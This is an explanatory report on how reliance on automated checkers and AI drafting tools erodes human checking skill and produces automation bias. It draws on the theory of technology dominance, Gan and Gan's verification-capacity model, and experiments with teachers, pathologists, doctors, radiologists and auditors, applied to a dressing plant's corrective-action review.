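Financial auditing has its own theory of how reliance on automation weakens checking, called the theory of technology dominance. In the 1980s the large professional services firms promoted "expert systems", programs meant to make scarce expertise widely available, but a decade later they had almost entirely abandoned them. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory in 1998 to explain why, and to predict when professionals rely on such tools and how that reliance affects them. TheorizeIt's *Theory of Technology Dominance* (2011), a wiki entry, defines dominance as the state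 in which the decision aid, rather than its user, takes primary control of the decision.

*An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates and develops the theory's eight propositions. Four concern reliance. People with little experience of a task rely on a decision aid, and rely on it less as they gain experience. Experienced people rely on it under narrower conditions: the task is hard, they know the aid well, and it works through the problem much as they would. The last condition is called cognitive fit. An investigator who always begins with the 5 Whys would probably rely more readily on an aid that sets out its reasoning the same way.

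The theory predicts that relying on a tool improves decisions when the tool's level of expertise matches the user's. When the two are mismatched, the least expert users run the greatest risk of a poor decision. Companies that hope to save money on senior staff by giving junior staff a sophisticated tool would therefore be exposed to that risk.

The remaining propositions are that, in the long run, continued use of an aid erodes auditors' abilities in the area it covers, and widespread use slows the growth of knowledge in the whole field. Sutton and colleagues add an account of how individuals lose expertise. Novices spend their effort on operating the system and come to overrate their own knowledge. Experts who trust the system stop taking part in its decisions, and these "skill lay-offs" push them back towards the level of novices. The theory also predicts that less experienced people rely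 more on the tool, so reliance and loss of skill reinforce each other.

Seethamraju and Hecimovic, in *AI Use in Auditing*, distinguish this loss through disuse from the case of new auditors who never learn the skill because AI has taken over the routine work. Repeated tests without AI would tell the two apart, because scores would fall only for auditors who once had the skill.

The evidence is better for the propositions about reliance than for those about lost expertise. According to Sutton and colleagues, one experiment tested all four reliance propositions together and another tested at least three. Both strongly supported the propositions they tested, except the one on familiarity with the tool, which neither could assess because every participant rated their familiarity as high. A later study of archived decisions supported all four. But these studies tested who relies on a tool, so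 they cannot establish that expertise declines afterwards. Sutton and colleagues still write that deskilling "invariably occurs" with prolonged use, but their own extension of the theory predicts that novices will learn more from systems designed to show them the underlying patterns in a problem.

### Why a better checker can leave people less able to check

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that pays to maintain its staff's skill and also has an automated checker, which sometimes stops working. Spending more on practice and training makes the staff better at finding errors, and the organisation has to decide how much of this spending is worthwhile.

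The model deals with one specified type of error, which a piece of work either contains or does not. People and the checker each provide noisy evidence, which combines into a single score. The score tends to be higher when the error is present, and the organisation rejects any work that scores above a cut-off. It sets the cut-off to keep the false-alarm rate at a chosen level. The probability of missing an error is then:

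mₛ(K) = Φ(a − b₀√(I₀ + NK + Gₛ))

The symbols have these meanings:

- mₛ(K) is the probability of a miss, given the state of the checker and the level of human skill.
- s is the state of the checker, either working or disrupted.
- K is human capability, meaning skill at finding this particular error.
- N is the number of inspection steps at which people apply that skill.
- I₀ is the baseline evidence, which is available even without specially trained people.
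- Gₛ is the evidence from the checker in state s. It is zero during a disruption in the simulation described below.
- b₀ is the size of the error, or how far its presence shifts the average score.
- a is the cut-off, calculated as Φ⁻¹(1 − α), where α is the false-alarm rate. A rate of 5% gives a cut-off of 1.645.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

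Gan and Gan measure evidence as precision, the inverse of the variance, so less noise means more evidence. They add the evidence from people to the evidence from the checker, take the square root of the sum, and multiply it by b₀. The result is the sensitivity index, d′, which a company can estimate from test cases.

Because the model adds the evidence together, extra skill prevents fewer misses when there is a good checker. With the values that Gan and Gan use for illustration (b₀ = 0.5, N = 4, I₀ = 1 and a 5% false-alarm rate), raising skill (K) from 1 to 2 without a checker cuts misses from about 70% to 56%. With a very good checker (Gₛ = 64), the same increase cuts them from about 0.6% to 0.4%. The extra skill requires the same investment in both cases, so an organisation with a good checker has less reason to make it.

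Gan and Gan simulate organisations that lose 15% of their capability each period and can replace it through routine practice or separate training. In the long run, the checker is down a fifth of the time, and outages usually last several periods. Each organisation pays for all the harm its missed errors cause and chooses the mix of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost. The organisations differ only in how informative their checkers are: Gₛ is 9, 25 or 64 when the checker is working.

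| Checker | Routine practice kept | Capability (K) | Errors detected, checker working | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the weakest checker, detection is 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the strongest, detection is 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, not far above the 12.6% expected from people with no training for the task. The organisation with the strongest checker has given up routine practice but kept a small amount of training, because the first units of training take fewer resources. It starts rebuilding as soon as the checker fails, but after ten periods it is still 6 points behind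 the organisation with the weakest checker.

All these percentages come from a model whose inputs Gan and Gan chose for illustration and did not estimate from any real organisation. A period in the model has no fixed length, so the recovery could represent ten weeks or ten years. The figures for the first failure are also a worst case, because they follow a long spell in which the checker worked. Gan and Gan prove that, under stated conditions, a better checker leads the organisation to invest less in human skill, but the size of the fall in a real quality department could be very different.

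### When letting skill fall is rational

The organisation with the strongest checker foresees the loss of skill, and its costs include every error it misses, but it saves more by practising less than it loses in the occasional bad interruption. When all three organisations start with the same capability, the cost per period is 1.835 with the weakest checker and 0.701 with the strongest. Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% with the weakest, but during interruptions it misses 41.3%, against 23.0%. If reviewers have become worse at working without AI, a manager can't conclude from this alone that the company made a mistake.

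But low average cost may be the wrong goal. An organisation could instead commit to detecting at least half of all errors whenever the checker is down. In the simulation, this adds no cost with the weakest and intermediate checkers, because organisations using them already keep enough skill. With the strongest checker, it adds about 15%. For dressings that go onto open wounds, such a minimum seems easier to defend than a good average, because a good average doesn't help a patient who gets a leaking pouch while the checker is down. The company also doesn't need to estimate how often rare failures happen, which it can seldom learn from its own records.

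The case for letting skill fall is also weaker when others bear part of the harm. If an organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46 and detects 23% of errors at the first failure instead of 50%. Suppliers often bear only part of the harm. The dressing plant would refund the hospital for the leaking pouches but might not pay for the infections.

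Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, suspect that companies leave such losses out of their calculations. Their protocol, developed at the AI lab of the bank Santander, scores a job for the knowledge and resilience the company would lose by automating it, and keeps the human role if either score is too high. This would help a company that had overlooked the loss. Gan and Gan's organisation has already counted the loss and still accepts it, so a minimum standard would change its decision but a better calculation would not.

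### How much skill to hold in reserve

If a company waits until the checker fails to retrain its reviewers, their skill may fall below the required minimum before the training takes effect. Suppose the company needs a capability of at least 1, loses 10% of its capability each period, and gets nothing from new training until four periods after the failure. If it has exactly 1 when the checker fails, its capability drops to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods, which is below the minimum each time.

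The company must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.372 to still have 1 in the last of those periods. The exponent is three because the stock shrinks three times, to 1.235, then 1.111, then 1.000. The new training begins to count in the following period. In general, the required starting stock is the minimum capability divided by q^(L−1), where q is the share of capability that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training counts.

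The required starting stock is quite sensitive to both the loss rate and the delay. It would be 1.63 at the simulation's 15% loss rate, and 2.09 with a 10% loss rate and a delay of eight periods. The stock measures capability rather than the number of people, so a company could not meet the requirement by hiring more reviewers who are equally unable to find the error.

The calculation assumes that no training is already under way and that checking by hand during the interruption restores no skill. The company needs a smaller reserve if either assumption is wrong, or if it can postpone decisions or use another check. It can also accept more false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the first failure from 21.5% to 50.6% in the organisation with the strongest checker. A quality department could do this by sending back every proposal that raises even slight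 doubt, though this would delay some good fixes.

### When people and checkers help each other

The result depends on skill becoming less valuable as the checker improves, but some tools make skill more valuable. For example, software that retrieves the film supplier's batch records is more useful to a reviewer who knows how film affects a seal. If improving such software makes expertise more valuable, the company has a reason to invest in both.

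In Gan and Gan's formula, skill and the checker can complement each other in this way only if the false-alarm rate is below 2.28%, and then only over a range where people and checker together detect less than half of the errors. When the limit on false alarms is that strict and the evidence is weak, most errors score well below the cut-off. Additional evidence from either source moves them closer to it, where further evidence makes the biggest difference. A quality department could easily be this strict by sending back fewer than about one in 44 sound proposals. But a better checker still reduces investment in skill if the checker can detect at least half of the errors with only the baseline evidence to help it.

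The formula also assumes that people and the checker provide independent evidence. If the reviewer and the software search the same archive of past leaks and both attribute the leak to operators, their agreement adds very little. And the model assumes that skill fades unless the organisation pays to maintain it. Studies in colonoscopy and aviation have linked routine automation to weaker unaided performance, but Gan and Gan acknowledge that none of them isolates the cause. In tasks where skill proved stable or cheap to maintain, a good checker would do little harm.

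The model omits automation bias. Its reviewers never defer to a checker that is wrong, so the model probably underestimates the danger during periods when the checker appears to be working.

### When the AI proposes instead of checking

Gan and Gan's model describes an AI that checks work, but in much corrective-action work the AI proposes the cause and remedy and a person checks them. The model fits best where software screens what someone else has written, as when the hospital group runs the plant's 8D report through a tool before its own reviewer reads it. It fits less well at the plant, where the AI's draft is itself under review and so cannot be used as evidence that it is sound. A reviewer with no other checking tool always has a Gₛ of zero in the formula, so the figures of 99.3% and 21.5% do not describe that reviewer.

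The weaker incentive to pay for skill does carry over, but for a different reason. A better checking tool catches errors that people would otherwise have to find, whereas a better drafting tool makes fewer errors. Suppose a training course raises the share of flawed proposals that reviewers catch from 50% to 80%. If 10 in every 100 proposals are flawed, trained reviewers catch three more per hundred proposals. If the tool improves until only 1 in 100 is flawed, they catch three more per thousand. The course costs as much as before, so a manager could reasonably cut it, unless the remaining flaws are more harmful than the old ones.

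The reserve calculation also applies here, since skill can fade and training takes time whatever the software does. But if a drafting tool fails, people must find the cause of the quality problem themselves, whereas they still have finished work to inspect if a checking tool fails. Bainbridge warns that recognising faults does not teach people to choose corrective actions. This suggests that a company should not count skill at judging drafts as skill at producing them. It may need to maintain and test the two separately.

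A drafting tool can also fail without an outage, as the plant's did when the film supplier changed and the tool's archive held no cases with the new film. The reserve calculation starts when someone recognises the failure, and at the plant that would have to be the reviewer. The plant therefore needs the reviewer's skill for every draft, not only as a reserve for emergencies.

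## Experiments on people reviewing automated advice

Much of the theory of automation complacency goes back to a flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

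For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than those with the changing one. When participants had nothing to do but monitor, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed.

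These people had stopped checking enough, since 20 minutes is too short a time to forget how to check. The constant condition also included a consistently poor routine, which suggests that a predictable system may lead people to check less even if it isn't very good. A drafting tool that gets one root cause in five wrong, month after month, might have the same effect on the reviewer at the dressing plant, who also has other work to do.

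But people in the simulation easily caught the failures once they paid full attention, whereas a reviewer can read every word of a flawed corrective action and still miss the flaw. Experiments in which professionals judge advice in their own field are therefore a better guide.

### Professionals who received wrong advice

Checking a grade is a simple case, because the right answer is easy to work out. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise, a list marking each of its five answers right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong. It was either too harsh, for a student who had four answers right and deserved an 8, or too lenient, for a student who had one right and deserved a 2. Half of the teachers read that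 a colleague had suggested the grade, and half read that an algorithmic grading system had. Then each teacher gave their own grade.

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labelled as the algorithm's, a raw difference of about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues estimate an increase of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference.

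The size of the error in both groups is at least as striking. The teachers had what amounted to an answer key, yet their grades were still off from the fair grade by well over a point on average, regardless of who had supposedly suggested the 5. It is unclear how much of that error came from the suggestion, because no teachers graded without one. The experiment does isolate the effect of the AI label, which was a fraction of a point.

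Goulas and colleagues attribute most of this effect to what teachers believed about the algorithm's ability and responsibility. That explanation has weaker support than the main result. Teachers reported their beliefs after giving the grade, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. They also rated the human grader's ability above the algorithm's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the algorithm because they thought it more able.

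If the asymmetry between harsh and lenient errors held in quality work, reviewers would object less when a customer's screening tool wrongly rejected a supplier's 8D report than when it wrongly passed one. The supplier would find this harder to accept than the hospital group would.

The label matters less in pathology, where an AI's estimate can be better than the expert's. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They first did this alone. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with the prediction of a real AI model, which was accurate on about half of them. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

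The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But a laboratory often needs to know only whether a sample has enough tumour cells for a genetic test, and one common test requires 25%. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also counted how often the experts' estimates fell on the wrong side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, an expert who had been on the correct side without the AI followed a wrong prediction to the wrong side. In 29, an expert who had been on the wrong side without the AI followed a correct prediction to the correct side.

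The study's 7% rate of automation bias comes from the 38 cases. That figure is a share of all AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among cases with bad advice must have been higher. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts differ widely when they estimate tumour cells by eye, and someone who repeats an estimate after two weeks may cross the 25% line by chance. Nobody in the experiment did the second round without AI, so there is no way to subtract those cases.

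Time pressure did not make the bias more common, as it occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. The wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to conclude much. If a quality manager gives reviewers more time, their mistakes might therefore become less serious but not less frequent.

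The experiment that most resembles the review of an AI-drafted investigation comes from Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Like the reviewer at the plant, these doctors were reading fluent text about the cause of a problem and had other evidence available.

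Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and those offered some flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. These scores seem to average all six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the other three, the loss on those cases would have been about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss would be larger still among the doctors who read the advice.

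The doctors who received flawed recommendations did worse than those who received good ones, but the trial had no group without AI, so they may not have done worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured unaided accuracy. According to the review, correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level. This is stronger evidence that a reviewer can know enough to get a case right and still get it wrong after reading the AI's answer.

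### How far expertise protects people

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues provides the best evidence on whether a company could solve this problem by giving the reviews to its most senior people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

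| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they were still wrong in more than half of the cases. Someone who saw only the cases where the AI was right would have had little way of knowing which radiologists could catch its errors. A quality manager reviewing a year of smooth approvals has the same difficulty.

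The drop from the middle column to the last overstates the harm, because correct suggestions presumably also raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. But it is hard to believe that very experienced radiologists would have misread more than half of those 12 mammograms without help.

The pathology data agree with this. In a later analysis of the same experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that people with more years in the field moved less towards the AI's prediction, as did people who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. The theory of technology dominance predicts this pattern.

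By contrast, people who felt surer of their AI-aided estimates had relied on the AI more. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign of independent judgement if it is reported after reading the draft.

Relying less on the AI is also not the same as relying on it well, because an expert who moves very little towards its advice will miss some of its corrections as well as avoid some of its errors. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's prediction had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own first attempt. They treat this as a moderate anchoring effect, meaning that the AI's number pulled people towards it. But they also point out that giving half of the weight to well-intentioned, independent advice is generally rational, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards it.

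Other kinds of expertise gave less protection. In the Greek experiment, the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching. The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. It was close to zero among older teachers, those without a postgraduate degree and those less confident with technology. Some of the confidence intervals for these comparisons overlap, so the evidence is too weak to conclude that young and well-educated teachers are worse at overseeing AI. But the result doesn't support the common assumption that people who are good with technology will be good at catching its mistakes.

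The doctors in Pakistan had training in AI, and flawed recommendations still misled them. A certificate from a 20-hour course is therefore weak evidence that an auditor can judge AI proposals, even though it is the kind of evidence an auditor would find in the plant's files. The training may still have helped, since the study included no untrained doctors, who might have done even worse.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. A teacher can verify a grade by counting the correct answers, but to verify a root cause, the reviewer at the dressing plant has to find the goods-in log, notice a date and perhaps book time on the sealing line to compare two films.

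### Auditors who discount AI evidence

Financial auditors, who examine whether a company's accounts are fairly stated, are the closest profession to quality auditors that researchers have tested. Both judge the claims of an organisation that would like them to agree. Several experiments suggest that financial auditors give too little weight to evidence from AI.

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, in *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gave 170 senior associates at the four largest accounting firms a fictional audit of how much a bank should set aside for loans that borrowers may fail to repay. The audit firm's analysis suggested that the bank had set aside too little and so overstated its earnings by $28 million. The firm had examined three property price indices, while the bank had used only the two most favourable. Half of the auditors read that the firm's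 human specialists had produced the analysis, and half read that its AI system had produced the same analysis. The bank's managers did not want to change their figure, and the auditors had to recommend an adjustment.

The experiment also varied how the bank had reached its estimate. When the bank had applied detailed market data in a uniform way, auditors recommended an average adjustment of $19.8 million if the contrary evidence came from human specialists, but only $11.2 million if it came from the AI. When the bank had relied on its loan officers' judgement, the source of the evidence made no significant difference ($22.1 million for the specialists and $19.9 million for the AI). Auditors seem to have discounted the AI only when the client's own method looked rigorous.

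Something similar could happen with corrective actions. Suppose the hospital group's screening tool correctly flags that the plant's 8D report does not explain why the leaks began on 4 March. The report has every box filled in, a neat Ishikawa diagram and a chain of five whys. A reviewer who is wary of the tool may dismiss the flag because the report looks thorough.

The finding is fairly fragile. Commerford and colleagues excluded 29 people who answered questions about the case incorrectly, which is reasonable because they may not have been paying attention. When those people are included, the combined effect of source and method is no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of participants had used AI on an audit, and the work predates ChatGPT, so auditors who now use language models every week might respond differently.

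A second experiment helps explain when the discounting occurs. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, gave 98 audit managers a case about an insurer whose reserves for future claims appeared to be $28 million too low. The disagreement was about how much people would drive after the pandemic. The contrary evidence again came from either human specialists or an AI system, but this time some auditors received only a brief outline of the method, while others also read the specific factors behind the forecast.

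With the brief outline, managers recommended adjustments averaging $19.2 million when the evidence came from the human specialists and $12.8 million when it came from the AI. With the fuller explanation, the averages were $15.7 million and $16.7 million, and the source no longer mattered. Commerford and Holman conclude that auditors rely on who produced the evidence when they have little else to judge it by. The comparison between human and AI evidence supports this better than the changes within each group do, because the rise from $12.8 million to $16.7 million was only marginally significant and the fall from $19.2 million to $15.7 million was not significant.

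The experiment did not test a detailed explanation with a serious flaw in it, so it does not show that AI tools should explain themselves at length. A language model can write specific reasons for blaming the operators as easily as for blaming the film. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

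Auditors may also resist AI because it threatens their view of their own competence. *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026), written for the University of Illinois, describes two experiments in which Mark Peecher and colleagues tested this with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Just before working through an audit case in which some of the specialists' advice drew heavily on AI, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. They believed the writing was unrelated to the case. In the second experiment, another group wrote about their journey to work.

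Participants who had written about a weakness discounted good AI-supported advice severely, and those who had written about their strengths discounted it less. The researchers suspect that many auditors already feel inadequate about AI without the writing exercise. Moone calls the results strong but gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. Relying more on the advice was an improvement because the advice was good. Nobody tested whether the same exercise would make auditors more willing to accept bad advice.

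All three lines of work concern how auditors treat evidence from an AI, but using AI could also change how carefully they work afterwards. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on this. Auditors will either complete a task about loan losses themselves or prompt a generative AI system to complete it. The first experiment will then measure junior auditors' motivation, and the second will measure the quality of more senior auditors' judgement on a later task.

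Holmstrom and Peters predict that people who hand over the first task will feel less in control, less competent and less connected to colleagues, and will therefore judge the next case worse. Their paper is a registered report proposal, which sets out hypotheses and methods before any data exist, so it is not yet evidence of the effect. If the effect is real, a reviewer who spends the morning prompting a drafting tool might review an unrelated complaint less thoroughly that afternoon.

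### Why doctors seem too trusting and auditors too wary

The design of these experiments could hardly have produced any other results, so they are weak evidence of a difference between professions. The trial in Pakistan gave doctors flawed advice and measured how much it hurt their performance, while the audit experiments gave people plausible, useful evidence and measured how much of it they ignored. A doctor who distrusted AI would have done well in the Pakistani trial, as would an auditor who trusted it blindly in the audit experiments.

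The pathology study comes closest to measuring both too much and too little trust in AI, and it found both in the same group of experts. They followed the AI across the 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 estimates. Rosbach and colleagues describe them as largely unwilling to accept a prediction that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the prediction was correct. But when they did follow the AI, they were wrong more often than right.

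A remedy that only makes reviewers more sceptical could therefore do harm. Suppose the software at the dressing plant had proposed comparing the old and new films, and the reviewer had rejected this because she had never known a film supplier to cause leaks. The plant would have kept shipping leaking pouches, as it did after she approved the retraining, but her rejection would have looked in the records like proof that human oversight was working.

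### When a person and an AI beat either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The average result therefore does not support the usual justification for human review, which is that a person and an AI together will do better than either would separately.

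When people were better than the AI, combining the two tended to produce better results than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse. Combining them also reduced performance on tasks that involved making a decision, while results were better on tasks that involved creating something. Approving a corrective action is a decision, so this finding is discouraging for reviewers. However, the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and few could have used anything like today's language models.

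The fewer flawed corrective actions an AI drafts, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on its work. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts are flawed, and a reviewer catches 60% of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones (a d′ of about 1.5). She stops 6 flawed actions but also rejects 9 good ones. If both errors are equally harmful, the plant would do better to approve everything unread. Her review helps only if approving a flawed action does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

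If the tool improves until only 2 in 100 drafts are flawed, and the reviewer is as good as before, she stops 1.2 flawed actions and rejects 9.8 good ones per 100 drafts. Her review is then worthwhile only if a flawed action does at least about eight times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is probably true for dressings that go onto open wounds, because a wrongly rejected draft may take only a few days of an investigator's time, but it may not be true for a misprinted box.

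Experiments with doctors show that people can fail to benefit from an AI that outperforms them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. The model alone scored higher than the doctors did, so those with access to it had good advice available but did not make enough use of it.

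Later results are more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, cites a trial in which a language model modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks. The study also suggests that the benefit may be greater when doctors have had training in AI or when the tool is part of a collaborative way of working.

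Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with professional radiologists. Giving them AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI did not have did. The second result is the most useful for quality work because it concerns what people can add. When combining the evidence, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information.

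The reviewer at the dressing plant would make the second mistake if she took the archive of past leaks as confirmation of the AI's proposal. The goods-in log is different because the software did not use it. A reviewer is more likely to improve on the tool by examining evidence it did not use than by going over its reasoning again.

This also limits what a company can conclude from an AI doing better than people on average. In such comparisons, the AI and the people usually work from the same case file. At the plant, the decisive fact was outside the file, and the reviewer could get it by walking to the goods-in desk.

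### From the laboratory to corrective actions

The experiments differ greatly in how often the AI was wrong and in what the researchers compared it with.

| Participants and source | How often the AI was wrong | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers, Goulas and colleagues | Always | The same wrong grade from a colleague |
| Pathology staff, Rosbach and colleagues | Inaccurate on about half of the images | Their own estimates two weeks earlier |
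| Radiologists, Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | Their accuracy with correct suggestions |
| Doctors, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 3 of 6 cases, in one group | Doctors with error-free recommendations |
| Audit seniors, Commerford and colleagues | No planted errors | The same evidence from human specialists |
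| Audit managers, Commerford and Holman | No planted errors | The same evidence from human specialists |

Researchers need frequent errors because they have each participant for only about an hour. If one recommendation in 50 had been flawed, most of the doctors in Pakistan would never have seen a flawed one. But an attentive person has many more chances to become suspicious of a tool that is wrong half the time than of one that is wrong twice a year, so reviewers at work could miss a larger share of errors than participants in these experiments did.

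Other features of a laboratory could push the rate the other way. No patient was harmed if a participant was careless. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of clinical background may have made their experts less diligent than they would be at work. A reviewer who has to sign a record and may have to defend it to the FDA has more reason to check carefully.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found less cause for concern than the laboratory studies. It compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and they did not differ significantly in any of five areas, from history-taking to treatment. The paper takes this as evidence that doctors were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. That is reassuring, but similar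 notes do not show that the doctors would have caught a serious error.

Most of these experiments also used an image model, an invented system or a language model that newer ones have since surpassed. Better models will give wrong advice less often, but their errors may be harder to spot. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the design of the Pakistani trial with ChatGPT-5.1, but to test a remedy, and every doctor received some flawed advice.

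No participants in these experiments judged a corrective action. The nearest work in industry is the Westermo study of AI-written root-cause reports, which did not use planted errors and so does not measure how often reviewers catch them.

The gap matters because a corrective action can be wrong in more ways than a grade or a tumour-cell count. A reviewer may correctly accept that the new film caused the leaks and still approve a poor remedy or an effectiveness check that is too small. Diagnosing a patient from a written case tests something like the judgement of cause, but it gives much less evidence of how well the same person would judge the remedy and the check.

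Reviewers of corrective actions can also postpone a decision, which the teachers and pathologists could not do. The teachers and pathologists had to give a number based on the evidence in front of them, and some had ten seconds to do it. The reviewer at the plant can send the draft back and ask for a trial of the two films. An experiment could fairly easily measure how often real reviewers do this when a draft looks finished.

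## Long-term studies of skill after automation

Most experiments on wrong advice are too short for anyone to lose a skill. To find out whether months or years of using a tool make people worse at working without it, researchers have to measure unaided performance before the tool arrives and again after long use. Few studies do this. Gan and Gan consider one of them, on colonoscopy, the closest to their own question of whether people can still check work when the automated checker is missing.

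### A fall in detection after AI arrived

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination, but the doctor still has to search for any the tool misses.

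Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reviewed the records of four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres belonged to a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. They compared unaided examinations from roughly three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

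Before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the rate fell at all four centres.

Doctors did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths after the AI arrived. They found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline in detection, but they suggest that the doctors were mostly missing less advanced growths.

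### What else changed in those months

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of other changes over the same period, and there were many. The later patients included more men, who have adenomas more often, but they were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for both differences. They could adjust less fully for the reason for the examination, because it was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones.

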